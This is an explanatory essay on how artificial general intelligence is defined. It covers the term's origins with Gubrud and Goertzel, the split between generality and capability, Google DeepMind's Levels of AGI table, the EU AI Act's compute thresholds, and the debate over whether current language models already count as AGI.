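# Defining artificial general intelligence: how general and how intelligent a system must be

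## What does "artificial general intelligence" mean, and why was the term needed?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do a wide range of tasks, roughly as one person can do the accounts, learn to drive and talk a friend out of a bad idea. People who use the term disagree about how wide the range has to be and how well the system has to perform across it. In September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia both spoke of AGI as having arrived, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test.

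The goal of building machines with general intelligence is as old as the field of AI, but the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is only about thirty years old. A few researchers wanted a new name for the goal because most of their colleagues had moved on to other work.

### General aims, narrow systems

The computer scientist John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The proposal rested on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that the proposed topics already included the use of human language and networks of artificial neurons.

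*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) quotes Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, who predicted in 1958 that machines would in time handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". It also quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Simon's forecast is about breadth, and Good's description adds a level of ability that no human reaches.

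Simon and his collaborators made an early attempt at a general system with their General Problem Solver of 1959, a single program for a range of problems. They also hoped it would lead to a general theory of problem solving. The project failed, but *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) credits it with helping to establish general intelligence as a goal.

Specialised work did better. According to *AI as IA* (2025), "AI" got a bad name during the AI winter, a slump it dates to about 1975–1995, and the field split into technical programmes with their own names, such as pattern recognition, data mining and decision support. Most of the resulting systems were narrow AI, meaning they were built for one task or domain. Helen Toner, who thinks the term AGI has outlived its use, gives the everyday examples of software that recognises zip codes, detects credit card fraud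 or filters spam. The famous example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. Narrowness comes in degrees. AlphaZero, a later program from Google, reached superhuman play at Go, chess and shogi, so it is less narrow than Deep Blue but still very narrow.

*Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) explains why some researchers objected to narrow systems even when they worked. Voss and Jovanović argue that the intelligence that matters in a narrow system is outside the machine. A programmer or data scientist works out how to solve the problem, and the software carries out the solution. For a different problem, the human has to start again. On this account, the field was applying human ingenuity to one goal at a time and had dropped the question of how to build a system that has general intelligence.

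Peter Voss was one of the dissidents, but not everyone who worked in AI then remembers the period as he does. Joanna Bryson, now a professor of ethics and technology, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that "AGI" worked as a pejorative. She says it divided researchers into those doing the meaningful work and everyone else, even though some of the supposedly limited goals, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped to advance machine intelligence. Her complaint seems fair, but it is about who got the credit. Voss's distinction still holds, because even a perfected chess program is useful only for chess.

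### How the phrase came about

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" comes from outside AI research. Gubrud, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology in 1997, warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off an unstable arms race. The paper needed a word for AI that could run a war economy without people, and it supplied a definition. Such systems would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, would reason with general knowledge, and would be usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that otherwise needs a human mind. They did not have to be conscious, *Nanotechnology and International Security* adds, or to have any other competence that their application did not call for. (Some accounts put the phrase much earlier. Science News'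 *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* dates it to the middle of the twentieth century, which is true of the aim but not, on present evidence, of the words.)

Hardly anyone adopted the phrase. Ben Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?* describes how it came into circulation separately a few years later. Around 2002, Goertzel and fellow AI researcher Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel knew this title would annoy people, since narrow AI is also real AI in its own way. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel found it a little flat but used it anyway.

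Voss and Jovanović instead credit Goertzel, Legg and Voss together with coining the term. Goertzel's account is probably safer to rely on, if only because he disclaims the credit in it. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, but citations usually give 2007.

The name also served a social purpose. In the interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Goertzel recalls organising a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 and discovering there that many AI researchers had ambitions of this kind, and even projects, which they kept quiet for fear of their reputations. A yearly conference followed from 2008, and Goertzel deliberately kept the conferences neutral about method. Earlier discussions of human-level machines had tended to tie the goal to a particular technique, but "AGI" named the goal without specifying how to reach it. That neutrality is one reason the term could later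 be adopted by people building systems quite unlike anything its first users had in mind.

Goertzel, who did most to spread the phrase, regarded "general" and "intelligence" as imprecise from the start. He thought that no real system would ever be totally general, because each would be better at some kinds of problem than at others, and that nobody had a very clear idea of what "intelligence" means. He did not much like the word "artificial" either.

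Companies then took over the term. Legg's DeepMind pursued AGI from the beginning, and OpenAI wrote it into its mission. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that all the leading vendors have since promoted their own interpretations. The meaning also narrowed. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions dropped the physical world once it became obvious that robots would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Other uses broadened the meaning. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that many people who now say "AGI" mean something far beyond human ability, or else consciousness or a soul.

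### Three terms that people confuse with AGI

"Strong AI" is the philosopher John Searle's name for the claim that a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one, but the futurist Ray Kurzweil has used it to mean much the same thing as AGI. The term "human-level AI", which McCarthy and the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson preferred, includes the standard of comparison, while "AGI" includes only the breadth. "Superintelligence" is the stage beyond AGI, at which machines greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually every domain, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, quoted in jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*.

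### The systems that people now argue about

The current argument is mostly about language models, which are programs that developers train on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word of a passage. This is a single task, but Agüera y Arcas argues in Musser's article that doing it well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world that the text describes. A model that has learned to do it can translate, summarise, answer questions and write programs without being built separately for each. Toner judges that the first ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, fell short of human level in most ways but was clearly general in a way that no earlier AI had been. Others do not call such models general. Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet first.

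On its own, a language model takes in text and puts out text. An agent is a system that acts. The model chooses a step, such as running a program or opening a web page, receives the result, and chooses the next step, until it finishes the task or gives up. Software called the harness runs this loop, supplies the tools, and keeps a memory of what has happened so far.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models with one another and with people, but the results depend on the harness more than one might expect. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3, for example, puts an agent in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so that it has to work out both the goal and the rules. According to the AGI Society's report, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness of ARC Prize, the organisation that ran the test.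 The same model scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Anyone who asks whether a system is AGI therefore has to decide first whether the harness is part of the system.

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems at a given time, and it moves quickly. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023, when Microsoft researchers saw "sparks" of AGI in it. It is now far behind the frontier, so a judgment about "current AI" should include its date.

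### Three families of definition

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises decision-makers to treat AGI as a family of related concepts instead of a single threshold. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) sorts the definitions by what each counts as an achievement into five kinds, plus a position that involves no measurement. Three broader kinds are enough for most purposes.

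A capability-threshold definition sets a level of performance, usually a human one, across a list of abilities. *A Definition of AGI*, for instance, sets that level at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides this into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, each with its own tests.

A generality definition emphasizes the range of tasks a system can do and how readily its competence carries over to new ones. *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, defines AGI as a machine whose competence transfers across arbitrary tasks and domains, unlike one that does well only at the problem its makers trained it on.

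An economic definition is based on the paid work a system can do or the workers it can replace. The best-known one is in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Gubrud's 1997 definition combined a comparison with the human brain, a requirement of general knowledge, and a test of usefulness in industry and war. Combining them caused no problems while every machine failed all three. Toner explains that AI has since turned out to be jagged, meaning excellent at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy, so a system can meet one definition of AGI years before it meets another. If AI had improved smoothly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, one system might have satisfied all the definitions at about the same time.

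### General enough and intelligent enough

These definitions repeatedly refer to generality, the range of tasks a system can handle, and capability, the level of difficulty or quality it reaches. Capability is what people loosely mean by how intelligent a system is. Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* treats the two as separate continuous scales, following Google DeepMind's *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023). Goertzel had made a similar distinction years earlier, in a conference paper that formally defined "generality of intelligence" as distinct from its degree.

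Under the two-condition criterion, a system is AGI when it is general enough and intelligent enough. This wording summarises a common view and is not any particular author's definition. The criterion rules out the calculator and Deep Blue because they are not general enough, and an early language model because it is not intelligent enough. It helps much less with harder cases because it doesn't specify how general or how intelligent a system must be. Todd concedes that any cut-off for generality is ultimately arbitrary, but finds the human level a natural place to put one. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that existing systems were already "pretty general and pretty intelligent", but she still declined to call them AGI. Her two claims are consistent with the criterion if "pretty general" is not general enough or "pretty intelligent"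 is not intelligent enough.

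## What would count as "general enough" and "intelligent enough"?

The two-condition criterion sets separate thresholds for generality and capability, and a system must meet both. If the criterion added the two together instead, a narrow system could qualify by being capable enough in its speciality.

A strong generalist, which handles most kinds of mental work about as well as a capable adult, meets both the generality and capability thresholds. A chess engine meets only the capability threshold, and a weak generalist, such as an early chatbot, meets only the generality threshold.

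"Intelligent enough" is ambiguous even before anyone sets a threshold, because capability can mean either a system's rank against people on the task it does or the difficulty of the problems it can solve. A pocket calculator, which is plainly too narrow, scores very high on the first measure because it does long division faster and more reliably than people do. It scores low on the second because long division is an easy problem, so by that measure it is neither general enough nor intelligent enough.

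### The Levels of AGI

*Position*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to quantify the criterion. They released it in 2023 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. It grades systems by capability, which it calls performance, and sorts them by generality into two columns. The systems in the cells are the paper's own examples.

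| Performance | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0, No AI | Calculator software, compilers | Humans working through a computer system, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| Level 1, Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
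| Level 2, Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Jigsaw's detectors of abusive comments; Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant; PaLI, which answers questions about pictures; IBM's Watson; the best language models on some tasks, such as short essays and simple code | Not yet achieved |
| Level 3, Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
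| Level 4, Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| Level 5, Superhuman: better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Not yet achieved; this cell is artificial superintelligence |

(Level 4 was originally "Virtuoso", and some accounts still use that name.)

From Level 2 upwards, the percentiles compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. A system is Competent at writing English if it does at least as well as the median adult who is literate and fluent in English, which is harder than matching the median of everyone. A general system's overall level is the level it reaches on most tasks, though it may do much better on some. In September 2023, for example, *Position* rated the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so it classed them as Emerging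 AGI overall.

These placements are out of date, because newer models have long since overtaken all four chatbots in the general column. Even in 2023 the placements were approximate. For example, DALL-E 2 counts as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw, although the Expert level is supposed to compare it with people who have learned to draw.

The scheme is still in use. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind report, uses "AGI" to mean "Competent AGI". It describes current models as superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough".

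Six principles lie behind the table, and *Position* proposes them as requirements for any definition of AGI:

1. The definition should be about what a system can do and leave open how it does it. An AGI therefore does not have to think the way people do, or be conscious.
2. It should include both generality and performance.
3. It should cover cognitive tasks and "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical skills add to a system's generality, but an AGI does not need them.
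4. Potential is enough. A system that could do the work qualifies even if nobody has deployed it, since laws or ethical worries may keep a capable system out of use.
5. The test tasks should resemble things that people value in real life, even where such tasks are hard to score automatically.
6. The definition should mark stages along a path instead of a single finish line.

The sixth principle allows rival definitions of AGI to correspond to different levels. *Position* matches OpenAI's definition, which refers to "most economically valuable work", to Exceptional AGI, and suggests that Competent AGI is closest to what many of the other definitions mean.

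The second principle is the two-condition criterion itself, but the table defines capability by percentile cut-offs and generality only by a verbal description. *Position* explicitly leaves open which tasks count towards generality, what share of them a system must master, and whether some, such as learning new skills, are compulsory. It is not quite consistent about the share. It defines the levels in terms of "most" tasks, but later expects the required share to be very high, though probably below 100%.

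### One system, four verdicts

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on whether the definition requires success on "most" tasks or "a very high share" of them. Suppose testers give a system 100 cognitive tasks. It does at least as well as an unskilled person on 97 of them. It reaches the median of skilled adults on 80, the 90th percentile on 55 and the 99th percentile on 30. The table shows whether it passes at each combination of thresholds.

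| Performance required | Tasks on which it gets there | More than half required | 75% required | 90% required | 100% required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | 97 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Competent | 80 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Expert | 55 | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Exceptional | 30 | fail | fail | fail | fail |

The same test results give this system a different rating depending on the share of tasks it must pass. It is an Expert AGI if more than half is enough, a Competent AGI if the required share is 75%, and only an Emerging AGI if it is 90%. If the system has to pass every task, it is not an AGI at any level.

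Changing the list of tasks has a similar effect. Suppose 15 of the 20 tasks on which the system falls short of the median involve learning an unfamiliar job over several weeks, and the testers rule those 15 out of scope. The system now reaches the median on 80 of 85 tasks, or 94%, which makes it a Competent AGI even under the 90% rule.

The example also shows that the two thresholds are not fully independent. *Position* defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. Raising that target from the median to the 90th percentile therefore shrinks the imaginary system's range from 80 tasks to 55, although it has lost no skill. (Whether anyone can measure generality without first fixing a target is a separate question.)

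### Generality in degrees

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, accept the distinction between generality and performance but reject the two columns. They argue that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting a system's impact requires knowing how narrow or general it is. They propose five grades of generality, plus a null value, G.0, for a system that cannot do a task in any domain.

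| Grade | What the agent can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.1, single speciality | Master one task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2, task domain mastery | Master a set of closely related tasks with a common structure | Waymo's driverless car |
| G.3, multiple task domain mastery | Operate successfully in domains that call on different cognitive abilities, such as language, logic and creativity | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
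| G.4, majority task domain mastery | Operate successfully in the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5, fully general | Do the whole range of human cognitive tasks in all domains | None |

The criticism is right, and the grades show differences that the two columns hide. The Levels table lists AlphaGo as narrow, and *Position* would put a fully self-driving car in the same column, although a car in traffic has to do several related things at once and AlphaGo only plays Go. People can also use the grades to state how general is "general enough". Someone who accepts G.3 should say that the generality condition was met by 2022, when ChatGPT came out, while someone who insists on G.5 will reject any system with a single gap.

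The generality levels still depend partly on performance, though. G.1 and G.2 require mastery, while G.3 requires only that the agent "operate successfully", so a program that plays every board game badly has no obvious grade. The scale is also coarse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3, although the version of Claude they graded could operate a computer and the version of ChatGPT could only chat. In a footnote, they describe the higher performance levels of the DeepMind scheme as "higher levels of generality", which suggests that performance and generality are easy to confuse.

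### Enough for what?

None of these schemes can determine where the thresholds belong, because "enough" has no complete meaning until someone specifies what the system has to be enough for. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes this point formally. It argues that a claim that a system is AGI must specify a family of tasks, how often each kind of task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as computing power, time and tools. Without these, the claim is undefined rather than false.

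Majumdar also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status, if the change brings in tasks at which it performs much worse. This is less alarming than it sounds, because any pass mark has this effect on those who only just pass. If the required share were exactly 80%, the imaginary system would pass, but replacing one task it does well with one it does badly would make it fail. The demand to name the tasks is the more useful part of the argument.

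Some purposes hardly need a precise threshold. Genewein and colleagues discuss how AI might progress from AGI to superintelligence, which they describe as outperforming large groups of human experts at virtually everything. They argue that this discussion only requires the two stages to be far apart. A scientist, an employer and a regulator need more precision, and each needs something different.

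A scientist who studies intelligence wants to know how a system's abilities compare with people's. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's successor to the Levels paper, divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. It proposes giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The resulting profile shows the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms in each faculty.

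Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles across ten faculties. A system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from this result.

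This is a stricter kind of breadth than the one in the Levels table, which counts tasks and so lets strength in many places outweigh a few failures. A profile shows the weakest faculty, so excellent reasoning cannot obscure very poor memory as it could in an average. However, the scientist cannot apply the test yet, because Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

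An employer needs a system that can do everything a particular job involves, and has little use for breadth beyond that. A firm that wants its invoices processed loses nothing if the system is bad at chess. Within the job, though, the employer may want more than a median score. Burnell and colleagues point out that speed matters too, since a system that fixes a software fault in one minute is worth more than one that takes six hours. They also say that cognitive tests can't replace trying a system on the actual workflow.

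The employer pays for the performance that its own staff can get, so it has reason to disregard the fourth DeepMind principle, that potential is enough. For example, *Position* rates DALL-E 2 as Expert in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users did not know how to write instructions that got the best pictures out of it.

Profiles can still help an employer decide what to try. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight capabilities for a group of AI systems. The systems differed in overall level but had much the same relative strengths and weaknesses. They were strongest in semantic memory (knowledge of facts and meanings), language and social cognition, and weakest in planning actions, instrumental reasoning and object permanence (the understanding that things still exist when out of sight). That profile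 might be good enough for answering customers' letters but not for planning deliveries.

A regulator has to decide in advance which systems fall under which rules. The European Union's AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition closely resembles the two-condition criterion, but its threshold is far lower than most thresholds for AGI because the basic duties are modest. Developers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

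The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the definition by looking first at the amount of computation used to train a model. The Commission decided that it could not list the tasks a model must be able to do, and it wanted a test that companies could run easily. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission calls computation an imperfect proxy for generality and capability, and lets the facts about a model override it.

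In its worked examples, a chess model trained with 10²⁴ operations is outside the category because it is narrow. A language model trained with 10²² operations is also outside if it cannot do a wide range of tasks competently. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations on a broad range of text is probably inside. The override is necessary because a system that only transcribes speech can pass the computation test and still be narrow. Above a second threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must also evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

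Breadth matters to a regulator because it affects how widely a system could do harm, whether or not the system matches people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that a specialised system can do serious harm in its own field but is unlikely to cause trouble in many sectors at once, whereas a general one might. A regulator may also need to act well before a system is good at everything. *Position* warns that the order in which a system gains skills could matter for safety, and that strong chemical engineering without strong ethical reasoning might be dangerous.

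Three evaluators could therefore reach different conclusions about the imaginary system that performs 80 tasks at the median level. A scientist would rate it lower if its 20 weak tasks were concentrated in one faculty, such as learning. An employer who needed only tasks among the other 80 could use it immediately, and a European regulator would almost certainly classify it as general-purpose.

### The case for a low bar

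Some people would set both thresholds low enough to say that AGI already exists. *AGI is Here*, a blog post of February 2026, argues that the newest models of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, were "minimum viable AGI", meaning AI "just general enough" for the label to be reasonable. It uses four criteria that its author would probably have accepted in 2018: the system can reason about new problems, can plan, can pursue goals (including intermediate goals that it sets itself), and is flexible enough to make a meaningful attempt at most tasks that a human can do.

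The post says the fourth criterion is debatable because the models could not make a peanut butter sandwich, but it attributes that failure more to the harness than to the models. It also acknowledges that the models are not the AGI people expected, which would keep learning after training, perceive the world through every sense and have a robot body.

The best argument for a low bar is that we should judge machines and people consistently. According to an essay quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models already provide. Another post makes a related complaint in its title, *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*. If an ordinary adult is the standard example of general intelligence, it seems wrong to require a system to do what no ordinary adult can.

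That argument supports a modest bar for capability, but it doesn't settle how wide the range of tasks should be. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that Legg distinguishes minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from full AGI, which covers the whole range of human cognition, including new scientific theories and symphonies. His bar for minimal AGI is low for capability but very demanding for generality. The system would have to pass a suite of all the typical tasks, and then teams with full access to it would have to search for months without finding a weak point. *AGI is Here*, by contrast, requires a system to attempt most tasks.

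The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus considers even Legg's standard of "typical human performance" too low. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, he objects that it replaces the more demanding definition he and Legg had discussed in public a year earlier.

Several readers replied to *AGI is Here* that if the bar is low, the term "AGI" doesn't describe anything important. One argued that AGI has meaning only in contrast to narrow AI, which does some things as well as a human but not others, so an AGI must match humans at everything. On this view, a system that does three important things very well is a good narrow system, and calling it AGI adds no information. This goes too far, because a system that can do 95 kinds of work out of 100 differs from one that can do three, and a word for the difference would be useful.

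A better objection is that nothing in particular happens when a system passes the low bar. The post concedes that the right moment for the label may have come earlier, with Claude Opus 4 or GPT-5, and it places the line where it does partly because the earlier models were easier to dismiss. One commenter instead proposed thresholds with obvious consequences, such as a model that can copy itself to another server and earn enough to pay its own running costs, or one that can replace a junior remote office worker. Another commenter borrowed the philosopher Toby Ord's analogy of friends walking up a mountain into cloud. Exactly when they enter the cloud may not matter, but at some point they need to rope themselves together.

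*AGI is Here* prompted readers to ask what the label was for. The author answered that it might prompt people to act to reduce the risk of catastrophe, for instance by pressing for a pause in AI development. The low bar may serve that purpose badly. One reader warned that people who hear that AGI has arrived and then find the models underwhelming will take the next warning less seriously. The same reader thought it more persuasive to describe what AI could do three years ago, last year and last month, which requires no agreement about where AGI begins.

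## Narrow systems already beat humans, so is generality what matters?

Even people who set a low bar for AGI do not count a chess engine. This suggests a simple argument that breadth is the key to the term:

1. Some narrow systems have long outperformed people in their own domains. After Deep Blue's win at chess, AlphaGo beat the best Go players about twenty years later, and AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any person could.
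2. Nobody calls these systems AGI.
3. Superhuman ability in one domain is therefore not enough to make a system AGI.
4. What these systems lack, and people have, is breadth. So breadth must be what the term picks out.

### Testing the steps

The examples of superhuman performance are mostly sound. IBM says a handful of such systems have arguably achieved a narrow version of superhuman intelligence. Games are a special case. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, explains that researchers have favoured them since the start of AI because their rules limit the scope, which makes them easier to study than the full complexity of reality. AlphaFold is an odder example of beating humans, because biologists find a protein's shape by experiment and nobody works it out in their head.

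A sceptic could object that a chess engine isn't intelligent at all, so it fails the capability condition and its exclusion from AGI is not evidence about breadth. Voss and Jovanović's view that the intelligence in a narrow system really belongs to its programmers supports this objection. The objection has some force against Deep Blue but much less against AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and had no human strategy to copy. AlphaZero is very good at a hard problem but is still plainly not AGI.

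Almost nobody calls these systems AGI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, puts protein structure prediction under "AGI systems with narrow capabilities", and a commenter on *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* says that chess engines achieved "narrow ASI or AGI" in 1997 (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Both have to add the word "narrow", which tends to confirm that "AGI" usually implies breadth. This usage is unsurprising, because Goertzel and his colleagues chose "general" to exclude narrow systems. Breadth could be essential to the meaning of "AGI" and still be unimportant for many other purposes.

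Chess engines lack more than breadth. They don't choose their own goals, for instance, or have any information about the world outside the board. So the fact that they aren't AGI doesn't by itself show that breadth is what matters. We can test this by imagining adding the missing properties one at a time. A chess engine that chose its own goals within chess would still not be AGI. A system that played chess, drafted contracts, diagnosed illnesses and planned holidays, all at the level of a good professional, would be a serious candidate even if it never chose a goal for itself. This suggests that breadth is what makes the difference.

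However, this only shows that breadth is necessary. The same reasoning shows that it isn't sufficient, since hardly anyone called the early chatbots AGI despite their range.

When two conditions are both necessary, it isn't clear what it means for one to matter more. A bachelor has to be both a man and unmarried, and neither condition is more important to the definition. But in a room full of men, you find the bachelors by asking who is married. Similarly, breadth was the more informative condition while the impressive systems were all narrow. The leading systems are now language models, which are all fairly broad, so capability distinguishes them better than breadth does. The argument from chess engines feels compelling partly because it comes from a time when broad systems were rare.

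It also depends on a fact that surprised people, which is that a machine's success on many tasks is not a reliable sign that it can do the rest. Among humans, skill in one demanding field is a fair sign of competence elsewhere, and a chess grandmaster can normally also book a train ticket. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that AI is likely to defy such patterns because it is jagged. The commenter who mentioned the chess engines adds that people made a similar mistake about language models. They expected any system with GPT's range to be able to do everything else a person does at a computer, and it could not.

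### The PhD, the child and the mouse

Comparisons between people also suggest that generality and intelligence are different properties. Someone with a PhD can solve much harder problems than a child can. But the child already talks, climbs, recognises faces, makes friends and picks up new games, and a doctorate adds no new kind of activity as broad as these. On this view, the person with the PhD is more intelligent than the child but not more general.

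A mouse finds food, avoids predators, remembers routes and raises young in a physical world that keeps changing, so it may be highly general without being clever. AlphaGo, by contrast, plays Go very well and does nothing else. Its earlier, weaker versions were just as narrow, so ability can rise a long way without any gain in breadth.

These examples depend on counting broad kinds of activity. If we count tasks instead, as "Levels of AGI" does, the person with the PhD is clearly more general than the child, because they can do tasks the child cannot, such as checking a proof or reading a contract. The mouse can do even fewer tasks than the child.

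The LessWrong wiki entry *General intelligence* gives a reason to doubt the mouse's generality that doesn't depend on counting tasks. Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only three times as large, yet they seem far better at learning a huge variety of domains. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a human can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside. By this standard, an animal that copes well with its surroundings is still quite narrow, because evolution supplied most of its skills in advance. A defender of the mouse could answer that humans are simply more intelligent, and that their intelligence, together with language and culture, gives them access to more domains.

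Breadth also cannot be fully separated from ability. A chicken can peck at a Rubik's cube, but random twists would be more likely to solve it. If pecking counted as handling the task, a chicken would be about as general as a person. The definition of generality therefore has to include some minimum level of performance. Above that minimum, breadth and ability can still vary largely independently.

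The everyday word "intelligence" could cover both generality and skill if we treat it as the product of the two. That explains why neither AlphaGo nor a mouse seems very intelligent overall, since each scores low on one factor. But a product has the same flaw as a sum, because enough skill can make up for very little generality.

The mouse also appears in an argument that generality matters more. A mouse's brain is built much like a human brain, only smaller. According to the argument, engineers who could build an artificial mouse could probably reach human intelligence by making it bigger, so generality is the hard part and capability follows from scale. This assumes that mice and people differ mainly in brain size. *General intelligence* supposes instead that human brains contain some set of factors that chimpanzee brains lack. If so, scaling up the mouse might only make it better at what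 mice already do. Nobody has built an artificial mouse, so the argument remains a conjecture.

### Tasks that nobody planned for

A more practical reason to value breadth is that people can put a general system to uses its makers never considered. The owner of a chess engine needs another program to translate a letter, which a language model can do on request. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), for example, describes connecting a general-purpose model to an automated laboratory run with Ginkgo Bioworks. In such a set-up, models propose experiments, receive the results and decide what to try next. The project reduced the cost of producing proteins by 40%.

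Todd also thinks that an AI with a narrower range than a person remains a tool that makes people more productive, while one that can do almost everything people do could act independently, more like an addition to the workforce. This seems plausible because most jobs contain many small tasks of different kinds, and a narrow system needs a person to do the ones it can't.

The weakness of the practical argument is that nobody can directly test a system on tasks that nobody has thought of. Aguilera Briones warns that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that whoever claims a system is general usually chooses the set. Outside testers can reduce the problem by using tasks the developer has not seen, but they still have to infer performance on other tasks from a sample. Aguilera Briones also gives the best reply in favor of judging systems by performance, which is that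 if a system does expert work across many paid jobs, demanding some further kind of generality looks like using metaphysics to deny an obvious practical fact.

### Replacing intelligence with generality

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, go further than the argument from chess engines. They want researchers who evaluate language models to stop asking how intelligent a model is and to ask how generally and reliably it performs. They find three assumptions behind the usual tests of machine intelligence:

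- Generality: developers should aim for a system that does many tasks. Dhar and colleagues define a model's generality as its average score over all the tasks in some environment, where each score lies between 0 and 1.
- Stability: there is a fixed set of important tasks, and a model's results on that set show how capable it is.
- Realism: intelligence is a real property inside the system and explains its scores. Formally, each model has a hidden list of numbers, and each task has a rule that turns this list into a score.

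Dhar and colleagues keep generality and reject stability and realism. To show that generality doesn't depend on the other two, they imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The generality engineer optimises the robot's average performance over all three sports and gets a flexible robot. The stability engineer assumes that handball and badminton are the sports that matter, and gets a robot that excels at those two and fails at polo. The realism engineer looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence", but the sports make incompatible demands and no finite list of numbers can capture them all.

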